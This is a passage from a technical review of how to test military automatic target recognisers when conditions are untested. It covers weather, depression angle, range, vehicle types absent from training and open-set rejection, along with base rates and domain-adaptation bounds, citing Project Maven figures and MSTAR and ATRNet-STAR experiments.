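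These data sets cover weather poorly. ATRNet-STAR has almost no variation in it, and Poster and colleagues describe the DSIAC conditions as favourable. The figures the press quotes most often come from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that has applied AI to military imagery since 2017. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate falls below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The article credits these numbers to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report.

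The available accounts of the programme's early exercises do not show how the percentages were measured. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a short summary of the Bloomberg report, describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice. C4ISRNET describes the corps's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, in which an algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open. Katrina Manson, who reported the Bloomberg article, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the corps gave her an unclassified demonstration in about 2023. The percentages may not come from any of these events.

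Air Force Times does not report the number of images, the object types, the sensor or the rule for counting an answer as correct. It also does not report whether the analysts saw the same images as the software, or how they did in bad weather. Even Maven's rate in good conditions is unclear, because it depends on what share of the test images came from adverse conditions. If Maven scored 60% overall and 30% on the adverse images, it scored 67.5% on the rest if a fifth of the images were adverse, and 90% if half were.

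The precision of the comparison with the analysts also depends on the size of the test. An approximate 95% interval for the difference of 24 percentage points would run from 2 to 46 points with 30 independent images for each, and from about 22 to 26 points with 3,000.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an earlier Maven algorithm, for video from ScanEagle drones, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. The fall from 80% to 60% is not evidence that the software got worse, because results from satellite images, drone video and different lists of objects are not directly comparable. The same problem affects comparisons with the Air Force's figure of about 25% for an experimental recogniser in 2021. The Maven numbers make it plausible that bad weather causes large losses in accuracy, but they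 can't be used to estimate the loss for another recogniser.

### Which losses can testers interpolate?

Field trials can't cover every condition, so testers want to estimate accuracy at an untested condition from results at the tested ones on either side. This works if accuracy changes smoothly between them.

In ATRNet-STAR, scores at one depression angle can be estimated from scores at the angles on either side. For networks trained at 15°, the average of the scores at 30° and 60° is within 3 percentage points of the score at 45° for all eight networks that use only the strength of the echo, and within 5 points for the two that also use its phase. The estimate is also within 3 points for the six detectors. These scores are averaged over 40 vehicle types and five scenes, so they may hide sharp changes for a single vehicle. The scores at all three angles come from the same vehicles and scenes,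 so the result supports interpolation within one collection but not at a new site.

Results can be interpolated between azimuths only when the steps are small. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,546 real radar images of four types of light aircraft, taken every 20 degrees, and tested it on 6,666 images taken every 5 degrees. It reached an F1 score of 93.4%, a measure that combines how many aircraft of each type the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that type. No test view was more than about 10 degrees from a training view. The task was also easier than ATRNet-STAR's, with four types at one airport instead of 40 types in five scenes. Over wide gaps, performance can't be estimated by drawing a straight line between tested azimuths, because it recovers in the mirrored and opposite sectors.

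In the DSIAC results, scores at two ranges poorly predicted the score at a range between them. YOLOv5s scored 96.6% at 1.5 km and 77.2% at 3.5 km. Linear interpolation gives about 87% at 2.5 km, but the actual score was 44.8%. While the number of pixels on the target falls smoothly with distance, the background changed abruptly. Testers who interpolate over one condition need to make sure that no other condition changes with it.

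Radar band and polarisation come as a short list of settings, with no values in between to estimate, so testers can usually try each one the radar will use. Weather is harder to test because it combines many quantities, including humidity, rain, wind and recent sunshine, so two days that both count as "cloudy" can give quite different infrared images.

### Predicting performance from the image itself

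An older proposal is to measure the image directly and predict the recogniser's performance from those measurements, instead of listing conditions. If range, haze and clutter affect performance only by changing the image, testers would only need to know how a new condition changes the measurements to assess it.

In *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007) tried this with 80 infrared images sampled from nine videos recorded at Eglin Air Force Base. They ran two target detectors on the images: GENIE Pro, which learned from examples marked by a user, and eCognition, which followed rules written by a user. For each image, the researchers calculated measures such as the contrast between the target and its surroundings, the amount of clutter, edge density and the number of pixels on target. They then used stepwise regression, which builds an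 equation by adding the measures that most improve the fit.

Measures of the test image alone explained 54% of the variance in GENIE Pro's detection rate and 29% of the variance in its number of false alarms. The researchers then added the distance of each test image from the training images. For a measure M, this distance is

D = |M(test image) − M(training images)|,

where the last term is the average over the training set. The variance explained rose to 80% for detection and 72% for false alarms. An image measure therefore predicts much better when the equation also includes how unusual its value is for that detector, just as the angle gap in Shaya's experiment depends on where the network trained.

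However, the figures are probably too optimistic. They describe how well the equations fit the 80 images used to build them, and the paper reports no test on other images. Frames from one video resemble each other, so the data may contain little more information than nine independent observations. On average, three measures unrelated to performance would explain about 4% of the variance in 80 independent images, but about 38% in nine. Selecting the best three from a longer list would raise both percentages.

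The detection equation has two other weaknesses. It predicts better detection when the background resembles the target more, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers also wanted a method that would work on images without ground truth, but two of the equation's three measures, that resemblance and the number of pixels on target, require the tester to know where the target is or how large it appears. Testers could estimate the pixel count from the range, but not the resemblance.

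The same approach explained only 23% of the variance in eCognition's detection rate, and the regression selected different measures. The two detectors had similar overall rates but failed on different images. Ralph and colleagues conclude that a single prediction model is unlikely to work for all detectors. Testers would have to fit the equation to each new detector, using a trial with enough varied images to show where that detector fails.

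## What happens with target types missing from training?

All the tests of angle, range and sensor used vehicle types from the training data. In use, a recogniser also encounters objects missing from that data. If it was trained on one T-72 tank, it may later encounter another of the same build, or one with extra armour or fuel drums. The recogniser's list of types includes a correct name for either of these T-72s. It has none for a new type of tank, or for a farm tractor that looks like an armoured vehicle in a blurred image. The recogniser still needs to tell these two apart, because only the tank is a military vehicle.

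### Another vehicle of the type, or a modified one

MSTAR has only one vehicle of most types, so it allows a test on new vehicles only for the BMP-2 and the T-72. Many experiments don't run even that test. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes the standard split, in which the same three vehicles of each of these types appear in both training and testing. Shaya's 99.1% on that split is therefore not evidence about new vehicles of any type.

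Other researchers keep some individual vehicles out of the training set. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017), a neural network scored 90.5% on vehicles whose serial numbers were in the training set and 84.1% on vehicles whose serial numbers were not. A training method that gives images of the same type more similar representations raised the scores to 96.2% and 89.8%, which left the gap at 6.4 percentage points. That gap is a rough estimate because there were at most four new vehicles, all BMP-2s and T-72s, which may be harder or easier to identify than the other eight types.

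The MSTAR test for "version variants" uses the same two types. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) includes this test among its extended operating conditions. Liu and colleagues list version variation among the MSTAR tests on which many methods have already reached peak performance. They add that good results on MSTAR don't show that the recognition problem is solved, because the data were collected under ideal conditions.

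A modified vehicle can cause a larger loss of accuracy if the developers trained the recogniser on simulated images of only one version. The SAMPLE data set pairs real radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones, which its makers matched to the real vehicles using detailed records. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) added real images of T-72s and BMP-2s that differed from the simulated versions, and accuracy fell by around 41%. The vehicles in the new test were also not exactly aligned with the simulated ones, which may explain some of the loss. The paper nevertheless describes its test as very favourable, because 75% of the simulated training data still matched the real vehicles.

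### Why a new type gets a known name

Most recognisers are closed-set classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of types. The network calculates a raw score z for each type, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

p(type i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over all the types on the list.

Oveis, Giusti and colleagues explain in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* that this forces the network to pick one of the known classes. The shares also depend only on the differences between the scores. If a recogniser for five types gives "tank" a score of 2 and the other four types −1 each, softmax gives "tank" a share of 83%. If all five scores are 10 points lower because the object matches none of the types well, the share is still 83%.

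An open-set classifier can also answer "unknown". The simplest version does so whenever the highest share falls below a threshold. Another common version uses distance. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the developers calculate how far the images of a type usually lie from that type's average. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) does this for the radio signals of drones. For each known type k, it sets the limit

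τₖ = μₖ + 3σₖ,

where μₖ is the average distance of that type's training signals from their centre and σₖ is the standard deviation of those distances. A signal gets the name of the nearest type if its distance is below that type's limit. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

If the distances follow a bell curve, this limit accepts more than 99% of known signals. It is calculated without unknown signals, so it does not control how many of those it accepts. In a small field trial, the limit is also doubtful for known types, since μₖ and σₖ may come from only one or two vehicles. A tight limit may then reject a T-72 with extra armour, and a loose one may accept a new tank as a T-72. No limit avoids both errors if the modified T-72 lies farther from the training images than the new tank does.

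Developers therefore often choose the threshold by experiment. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) did so for MSTAR, rejecting a vehicle if its likelihood ratios for all the known types fell below the threshold. But a threshold that suits a few unknown types may not suit others. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) warns that such a threshold becomes less accurate as more new types appear and eventually stops filtering them out effectively.

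### What it costs to reject unknown vehicles

Moving the threshold to catch more unknown vehicles also rejects more known ones. Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of unknown vehicles caught against the share of known ones rejected. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen image of an unknown vehicle gets a higher "unknown" score from the classifier than a randomly chosen image of a known one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

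Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tested how networks handle target types missing from training, using SAMPLE images and more vehicles from MSTAR. They trained the networks on simulated images, with up to 250 real ones added. The training data contained ten target types for the networks to name and three more types labelled only as non-targets. The test also included types absent from training. The training method pushes the network's internal values towards zero for non-targets and away from zero for targets, so an image that produces small values counts as "unknown".

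| Networks and real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on known targets alone | Accuracy with unknown vehicles and the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no real images | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| One network, 250 real images | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| Average of 25 networks, no real images | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| Average of 25 networks, 250 real images | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |

With 250 real images, averaging 25 networks raised the AUROC to 0.952, but accuracy still fell from 92.2% to 74.0% when the calculation included the unknown vehicles and the threshold. Flynn and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the system accepting unknown vehicles as one of two target types.

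The AUROC alone doesn't give the rates at any particular threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of known and unknown vehicles followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.952 would allow the system to detect 88% of unknown vehicles while falsely rejecting 12% of known ones. Detecting 95% would mean falsely rejecting 24%. The actual results were probably worse, because the 88% setting implies an overall accuracy of at least 80%. The threshold also gave the largest difference between the two rates, and users can find it only if they have examples of the unknown vehicles or good stand-ins for them.

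*Open Horizons* (2025) directly measured how many known objects are rejected when the threshold is set to reject 95% of unknown ones, using general images instead of radar. Of the twelve combinations of network and scoring method it compared, the best rejected 37.6% of known objects, and every combination that used the older ResNet-50 network rejected more than 84%. The bell-curve calculation would have predicted about 51% for the best combination, so its predictions can be much too high or much too low.

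Unknown objects that closely resemble a known class are the hardest to reject. In a test on bird photographs, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that a classifier accepted 16.3% of all unknown birds as known species. Among those it had classified with at least 90% confidence, it accepted 44.2%. Better image features raised accuracy on known species but did not remove the problem. A new tank that resembles one in the training data is likely to cause the same kind of error, and a system that sends only low-confidence answers to an analyst would miss it.

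More training images of the known types may help classifiers detect types missing from training. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained classifiers on seven MSTAR types and tested whether they could detect the types held out. With more training images per known type, the classifiers detected the held-out types significantly better, but their detection of other unfamiliar images stayed about the same.

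### Types missing at one angle

A type can also be missing from only part of the training data. An armed force might have images of 40 types at a shallow depression angle but of only 30 at a steep one. Shaya simulated this with ATRNet-STAR, training ConvNeXt at two depression angles, A and B, and testing it at B.

He divided the 40 types into four fixed groups of ten and ran the experiment four times, each time leaving a different group out of the training images at B, so every type was missing once. The missing types had 230 training images each, all at A. The other 30 types each had 115 at A and 115 at B. He could then compare each type's accuracy when missing with its accuracy in the earlier angle experiment, where all 40 types had 230 images each at A and none at B. The table gives averages over three training runs.

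| Angle A and test angle B | Gap | Accuracy with no type at B in training | Accuracy on missing types | Accuracy on the other 30 types | Missing-type images that got the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Accuracy on the missing types fell when other types had training images at the test angle, even though the missing types had just as many training images of their own. It fell from 22.4% to 9.0% at a 45° gap and by 2.4 points at a 15° gap.

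Shaya's explanation is that the network learned to treat the look of angle B as a sign of the 30 types it had seen there. The formula that combined a vehicle's appearance with its place also works for angles:

P(type | appearance, angle) ∝ P(appearance | type, angle) × P(type | angle).

In the training data, the last term is zero for the ten types missing at angle B, so a network can reduce its training errors by never assigning those types to images that look as if they were taken from B.

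The wrong answers fit this explanation. At the 45° gap, the network gave 89.5% of the images the name of one of the 30 types present at B, whereas random guessing among all 40 types would give 75%. Another 9.0% got the correct name, so only 1.5% got the name of one of the other nine missing types. That 1.5% is less than 2% of the errors, compared with 23% if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong names. However, an image at 60° may look more like another vehicle at 60° than like its own type at 15°. That would produce a similar pattern even if the network had not learned the angle as a cue, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

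Having images of only some types at B is still better on average than having none. At the 45° gap, accuracy over all 40 types was about 54%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at B. But a trial at B would probably use the types that developers had already recorded there, so it would measure the 69% accuracy on those types and miss the 9% accuracy on the rest.

The experiment covers three pairs of angles and one way of dividing the types, and the test is always at the steeper angle. Results depended heavily on which types were missing. Accuracy on the missing types ranged from 2.7% to 13.1% at the 45° gap and from 18.5% to 40.5% at the 30° gap. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but he counted only the type names the network gave, and the network had no "unknown" option.

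He suggests comparing the angle of each new image with the nearest training angle for every candidate type, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This doesn't require a better network, since the system already has the angle. Checking only the type that the network predicts would not be enough, because when some types have a 45° gap, the network usually predicts one of the 30 that have none. Checking all 40 types would catch the problem, but it could send every image from that angle to the analyst. It also can't help with a type that is missing from the list altogether.

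### How many new types did the trial include?

A recogniser can also discard a target of a new type before classifying it. Zhou and colleagues describe the classical radar system as three stages, the first two of which discard background and false alarms. Those stages may discard a vehicle unlike those in training, so testers may want to know whether the recogniser at least detects new types as vehicles.

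When testers want to make a claim about new types in general, the sample size is the number of new types in the trial. If they try five and the recogniser detects all five, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, on the share of new types it can detect. A hundred passes at each type would show more precisely how well the recogniser detects those five, but would leave the bound at 55%. If it missed one of the five, the bound would fall to 34%. To claim that it detects at least 90% of new types, testers would need to try 29 without a miss, nearly three times as many types as the public MSTAR set contains. They also have to decide beforehand what counts as detecting a type, such as finding it in at least nine passes out of ten.

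The bound improves slightly if only a short list of types matters. If testers draw five types at random from a list of 20 and the recogniser detects all five, they can claim that it detects at least 12 of the 20, or 60%. They cannot claim more because, if eight types on the list were undetectable, the chance of drawing none of them would still be 5.1%.

Both bounds require target types drawn at random from those that matter, but testers have to use the vehicles they can get. Old and widely exported types are easier to obtain than new ones, and an adversary's latest vehicle may be unavailable. Publication narrows the selection further. Liu and colleagues point out that the public MSTAR data do not include all the targets.

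Available types are also often related. MSTAR, for example, has both the BTR-60 and its successor, the BTR-70. A recogniser trained on the BTR-60 will probably detect a held-out BTR-70 as a vehicle, so the test is too easy to support a claim about detecting new types. The same test may be too hard for a claim about answering "unknown", because a close relative is more difficult to reject than an unfamiliar design.

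The same counting applies to objects that are not targets. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) inserts simulated images of a tree and a country house into MSTAR backgrounds to check that a vehicle detector ignores them. It uses 21 images of each, but these cover only two objects, and neither looks much like a tank. Excavators, tractors and heavy lorries would be a more demanding test.

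### How common are the look-alikes?

Even if a recogniser's error rates stay the same, its alarms become less trustworthy when most of the vehicles it encounters are civilian. Let d be the share of military vehicles that it reports as military, f the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly reports as military, and π the share of military vehicles among all vehicles. The proportion of alarms that are correct is

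πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

The table applies this to 10,000 vehicles, for a recogniser that reports 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones.

| | Half of the vehicles are military | One in 100 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 5,000 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 15% |

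Field trials tend to resemble the left-hand column because the crew sets out the vehicles of interest. On an ordinary road, more than five out of six of the same recogniser's alarms would be false. For 90% of its alarms to be correct, it would have to raise false alarms on no more than about one civilian vehicle in 1,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing it on roughly 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

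The false-alarm rate f also changes with the mix of civilian vehicles. A recogniser might wrongly report 1% of cars and 60% of excavators as targets. If 1 in 100 civilian vehicles is an excavator and the rest are cars, f is 1.6%. On a building site where half are excavators and half are cars, f is about 30%. A trial that used only cars would give an estimate of 1% for both places.

"Unknown" answers have the same problem. Suppose a recogniser correctly labels 88% of vehicles of types missing from training as "unknown", but also gives that label to 12% of vehicles of known types. If one vehicle in 100 is of a missing type, only 7% of the "unknown" answers will be correct, and an analyst would have to check about 14 of them to find one such vehicle.

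## Can performance be guaranteed in untested conditions?

If testers know a recogniser's error rates for cars and for excavators, they can calculate its false-alarm rate for any mix of the two, but not for a kind of vehicle, an angle or a site that the trial never included. Two classifiers could give the same answer on every image from a trial at shallow angles, yet at steep angles one could always be right and the other always wrong. Testers couldn't tell from the trial which one to choose for steep angles, and more images from shallow angles would not help.

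The testers could run both classifiers on images from steep angles and see that the answers differ, but without the true labels they wouldn't know which was right. According to Pfister and Bühlmann's *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024), ordinary statistical assumptions are enough to estimate a quantity such as accuracy within the support, the set of conditions that occur in the data with a probability above zero. Estimating it outside the support requires further assumptions about how the quantity behaves there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes a similar point about the rule that links images to labels. Many rules fit the data equally well but differ outside the support, so nobody can estimate how much the rule has changed there.

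### The range of possible accuracy

Suppose a share p of the recogniser's use lies outside the support, and its accuracy inside the support is a. The tested conditions contribute (1 − p)a to overall accuracy. The untested ones contribute nothing if the recogniser is always wrong there, and p if it is always right. Therefore

(1 − p)a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ (1 − p)a + p.

If the classifier is 90% accurate in the tested conditions and 30% of passes occur in untested ones, its overall accuracy can lie anywhere from 63% to 93%. A million passes in the tested conditions would establish the accuracy there almost exactly, but the overall range would still be 30 points wide. The invented trial had only 30 passes, 27 of them correct, so accuracy in the tested conditions could be anywhere from 73% to 98%, and the overall range grows to about 51% to 99%.

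Even a clear difference between two recognisers in a trial may not show which is better overall. If one scores 95% and the other 85%, the first is certain to be better overall only if less than about 9% of use is in conditions the trial didn't cover.

Accuracy can fall sharply in untested conditions, although a fall to zero is an extreme case. Shaya's network correctly named only 9% of images of vehicle types whose nearest training images were 45 degrees away. Guaranteeing more than 63% accuracy overall requires an argument that accuracy in the untested conditions cannot fall below some minimum. A minimum of 50% in those conditions, for example, would raise the overall guarantee to 78%.

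### Conditions that the trial tested only rarely

The hypothetical trial included steep angles in three of its 30 passes. Suppose that steep angles make up 90% of use instead of 10%. Testers can correct for this difference if they assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. For trial scores, the corresponding assumption is that accuracy at steep angles and accuracy at shallow angles are each the same in use as in the trial.

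Importance weighting then counts each pass in proportion to

w = (share of its condition in use) / (share of its condition in the trial).

Each steep pass gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each shallow pass gets 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The recogniser was right in 24 of 27 shallow passes, or 89%, and in every steep pass. The reweighted estimate is therefore 0.1 × 89% + 0.9 × 100%, or about 99%.

This estimate depends almost entirely on three passes. A common formula for the effective sample size after weighting is

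(Σw)² / Σw²,

which gives 30² / 243.3, or about 3.7 passes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call the formula a heuristic, and a direct calculation is just as discouraging. Three successes out of three give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/3), or 37%, for accuracy at steep angles. Even if accuracy at shallow angles were exactly 89%, overall accuracy could be as low as 42%.

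The usual margin of error would hide how small the effective sample size is. Every heavily weighted pass was a success, so the standard formula gives 99% plus or minus 1.7 points. Testers who report a reweighted score should therefore also report the effective sample size. Dividing the 30 passes equally between steep and shallow angles would have raised the effective sample size to about 18.

The correction also depends on which conditions the testers record. If all three steep passes took place on a dry morning but most steep passes in use are over wet ground, the label "steep" covers two different conditions. Weighting the results by angle then gives the wrong accuracy, even though the mix of angles is right.

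### A bound on the error in new conditions

Importance weighting fails when the new conditions never occurred in the trial, because the weight would be infinite. A well-known theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, covers this case too. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers, such as "military" and "civilian". With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a chosen class satisfies

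E_new(h) ≤ E_trial(h) + ½D + 4√([2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m) + λ.

E_new(h) is the error rate in the new conditions. E_trial(h) is the true error rate in the trial conditions, which a small trial estimates only roughly.

D measures how differently the class of classifiers treats the two sets of images. It is twice the largest change, from one set to the other, in how often two classifiers in the class disagree. Testers can estimate D without labels by measuring how well a classifier can tell trial images from new ones.

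The third term allows for error in estimating D from m unlabelled images from each setting. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. For a simple linear classifier using ten measurements, V is 11. With 6,000 independent images from each setting and 95% confidence, the third term alone is then about 75 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 2.2 million independent images from each setting. A deep network is far more flexible, so the bound gives no useful figure for a small trial.

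The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the trial and in the new conditions that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is large when the two settings need different rules. If a small warm shape was always a tank at the trial site but is usually a tractor at the new one, no single classifier that sees only that shape can do well at both.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In the new conditions, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds the rate in the trial by at most ½D, and the rate in the trial is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates there. The error rate of h in the new conditions is therefore at most E_trial(h) + ½D + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates in the trial and in the new conditions.

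Calculating λ requires labels from the new conditions. Testers with enough labels could measure E_new(h) directly and would not need the bound. Without those labels, testers have to assume that λ is small. An alternative bound in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) includes a measure of how far the two supports fail to overlap.

Recent theory has tightened the bound but has not removed λ. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) points out that the usual approach counts the best classifier's training error twice, once on its own and once inside λ. Stavropoulos avoids this by changing the goal of training, so that the trained classifier must disagree with each classifier in the class no more often than that classifier is wrong on the training data, within a small tolerance. The trained classifier's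 error in the new conditions is then at most the sum of λ, the tolerance and a measure of how much the two sets of images differ. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time in both settings and the images don't differ, the guaranteed maximum error falls from 30% to 20% plus the tolerance.

Stavropoulos also studies learners that may refuse to give a classifier when they can't certify it for the new images. Such a learner must accept if the new images have the same distribution as the training images. But the guarantee still includes λ, so the learner can accept a site where the images resemble the training images but the correct labels have changed.

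A few labelled passes from the new site do help. Testers can average the error rates from the new site and the old trial, with weights α and 1 − α. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show that the true value of this average differs from the true error at the new site by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ), where D is here the true divergence. If ½D + λ is 30 points and α is 0.8, the difference is at most 6 points. However, with α this high, the estimate relies mainly on the few new passes, so its sampling error is large.

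### Why no learning method can avoid the assumptions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no algorithm can manage without a small D or a small λ, even when it also uses unlabelled images from the new site and covariate shift holds.

The construction places images at finely spaced points along a line. The training images occupy the odd-numbered points and are all trucks. The new images, which the classifier meets in use, occupy the even-numbered points and are all trucks in one possible world and all tanks in another. The learner receives exactly the same labelled training images and unlabelled new images in both worlds. If it calls a share s of the new images tanks, its error rate is s in the first world and 1 − s in the second. These rates add up to 1, so the learner is wrong at least half the time in at least one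 of the worlds.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no point has two different labels. D is also small, because a simple classifier that divides the line at one place can't separate odd points from even ones. So covariate shift and a small D together don't guarantee success. A second construction keeps λ small but puts all the new images in a region where training data are scarce, and the learner fails again. When D and λ are both small, ordinary training works and the covariate shift assumption adds nothing.

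The result for the alternating points would hold even if the training and new images had some points in common. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that each missing point could be given a tiny probability, and a learner with a limited sample would still hardly ever see those points. Similarly, no two radar images of a vehicle match pixel for pixel, so the assumption that identical images have identical labels rules out very little. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much cheaper.

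Reweighting the training data is risky for the same reason. Suppose each image is described by a measurement from 0 to 1, and the classifier calls every image below a single cut-off a tank and the rest trucks. The training images are spread evenly over this range, with trucks between 0.7 and 0.9 and tanks elsewhere. The best cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of them. Now suppose every image in use lies above 0.9. Reweighting the training data to match moves the cut-off to 1, so the classifier calls all of these images tanks. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if they are tanks, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are trucks at the new site, and the available data are the same in both cases.

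These are worst-case results, and real sites are not chosen to deceive a classifier. The results show that a guarantee needs an assumption about how new conditions relate to the tested ones, not that a recogniser will fail in new conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly argues that such assumptions should be testable, plausible or enforced by how the data are collected.

### Smooth or steady change

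Accuracy might change gradually with angle or range, in which case results in one condition limit how much accuracy can differ in similar conditions. Suppose experts assume that accuracy changes by at most 1 percentage point per degree of depression angle. If it is 90% at 15° and 80% at 45°, then at 30° it must lie between 75% and 95%. Sampling error in the two measured rates widens this range.

Pfister and Bühlmann take the limit from the data instead. They assume that a function changes no more steeply outside the support than it does somewhere inside it. If the slope inside lies between s_min and s_max, and x is the last tested angle, then accuracy t degrees further on satisfies

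a(x) + s_min × t ≤ a(x + t) ≤ a(x) + s_max × t.

Their full method also handles several variables and can limit the curvature instead of the slope. The bounds equal the function inside the support of the data and widen with distance from it.

The bounds fail if the steepest change lies outside the tested range. In ATRNet-STAR, the accuracy of the ConvNeXt network trained at 15° fell by 18.1 points between 30° and 45°. Accuracy at 60° was 21.3%, below the minimum of 27.0% expected if that fall was steady and no steeper fall occurred elsewhere. A small trial also gives poor estimates of slopes, because each slope depends on the difference between two uncertain rates.

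A weaker assumption is that accuracy never improves as range increases. The result at 4 km is then a lower limit on accuracy at all shorter ranges, and accuracy at 3 km must lie between the results at 2 and 4 km. Beyond 4 km, the same result is an upper limit, and the assumption provides no lower one. Testers who rely on this assumption therefore gain most by testing at the longest range they expect in use.

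A small trial can refute either assumption only if the violation is large, and a trial of any size can detect only violations within the range it tests. In the DSIAC videos, YOLOv5s scored lower at 2.5 km (44.8%) than at 3.5 km (77.2%). If these were success rates for independent passes, about 32 passes at each range would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference, but detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

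### Conditions drawn at random

Testers can also define a population of conditions, such as all the sites on a list, and draw the trial sites from it at random. If they test n sites and later draw another in the same way, each of the n + 1 sites is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the classifier scores lower at the new site than at every tested one is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). That limit is 50% after one trial site, 25% after three and 5% after 19. This holds however accuracy varies from site to site.

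The zero-failure rule gives a similar guarantee about the whole list of sites. If the recogniser reaches an agreed score at every tested site, a test at one site shows with 95% confidence that it would reach that score at 5% or more of the sites on the list. Tests at three sites raise that minimum to 37%. Raising it to 90% takes 29 sites, the same as the number of new vehicle types needed for a 90% guarantee.

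Testers have to sample at random the same kind of unit that their claim covers. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, show this with simulated aircraft engines. They set error margins for predictions of remaining engine life that should have contained the true value 95% of the time for new engines. One method achieved 96% when they set the margins using whole engines held back from training. That fell to 90%, and 78% in the worst group, when they used random rows of data, so that measurements from the same engine appeared in both the training data and the data used to set the margins. By analogy, margins based on random frames would be too narrow for new vehicles, even at the same site.

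Random selection is easier to defend than smoothness because testers can enforce it, and an auditor can check the record of how they chose the sites. The scores from a small trial would rarely reveal a biased choice. In practice, though, testers use the ranges they have access to. The guarantee is also an average over the list of sites, so it doesn't apply to any particular site, and it no longer holds if next year's sites or weather come from a different population.

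### A limit on the size of the shift

Distributionally robust methods calculate the worst performance over all new conditions within a stated distance of the tested ones. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two settings. If it is at most ρ for conditions and outcomes together, accuracy falls by no more than ρ. For example, if a recogniser is 90% accurate in the trial and ρ is 10 percentage points, it is at least 80% accurate in the new conditions.

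The error rate can also be bounded if no condition is more than Γ times as common in use as in the trial and the error rate within each condition stays the same. The overall error rate in use is then at most Γ times the rate in the trial. For example, if Γ = 3, a 10% error rate in the trial can rise to at most 30% in use.

Both limits quickly become too weak to be useful. When steep angles go from 10% of passes to 90%, the total variation distance in the mix of angles is 0.8 and Γ is 9, so both limits guarantee an accuracy of only 10%. Γ is infinite for a condition the trial never included.

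Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the tested conditions would have to move to match the new ones, and it remains finite even when the two don't overlap. Pfister and Bühlmann mention robust methods based on it as an exception to the usual requirement of overlap. For example, if accuracy changes by at most 1 point per degree and the angles move by 10 degrees on average, accuracy falls by at most 10 points. The limit of 1 point per degree is again a smoothness assumption.

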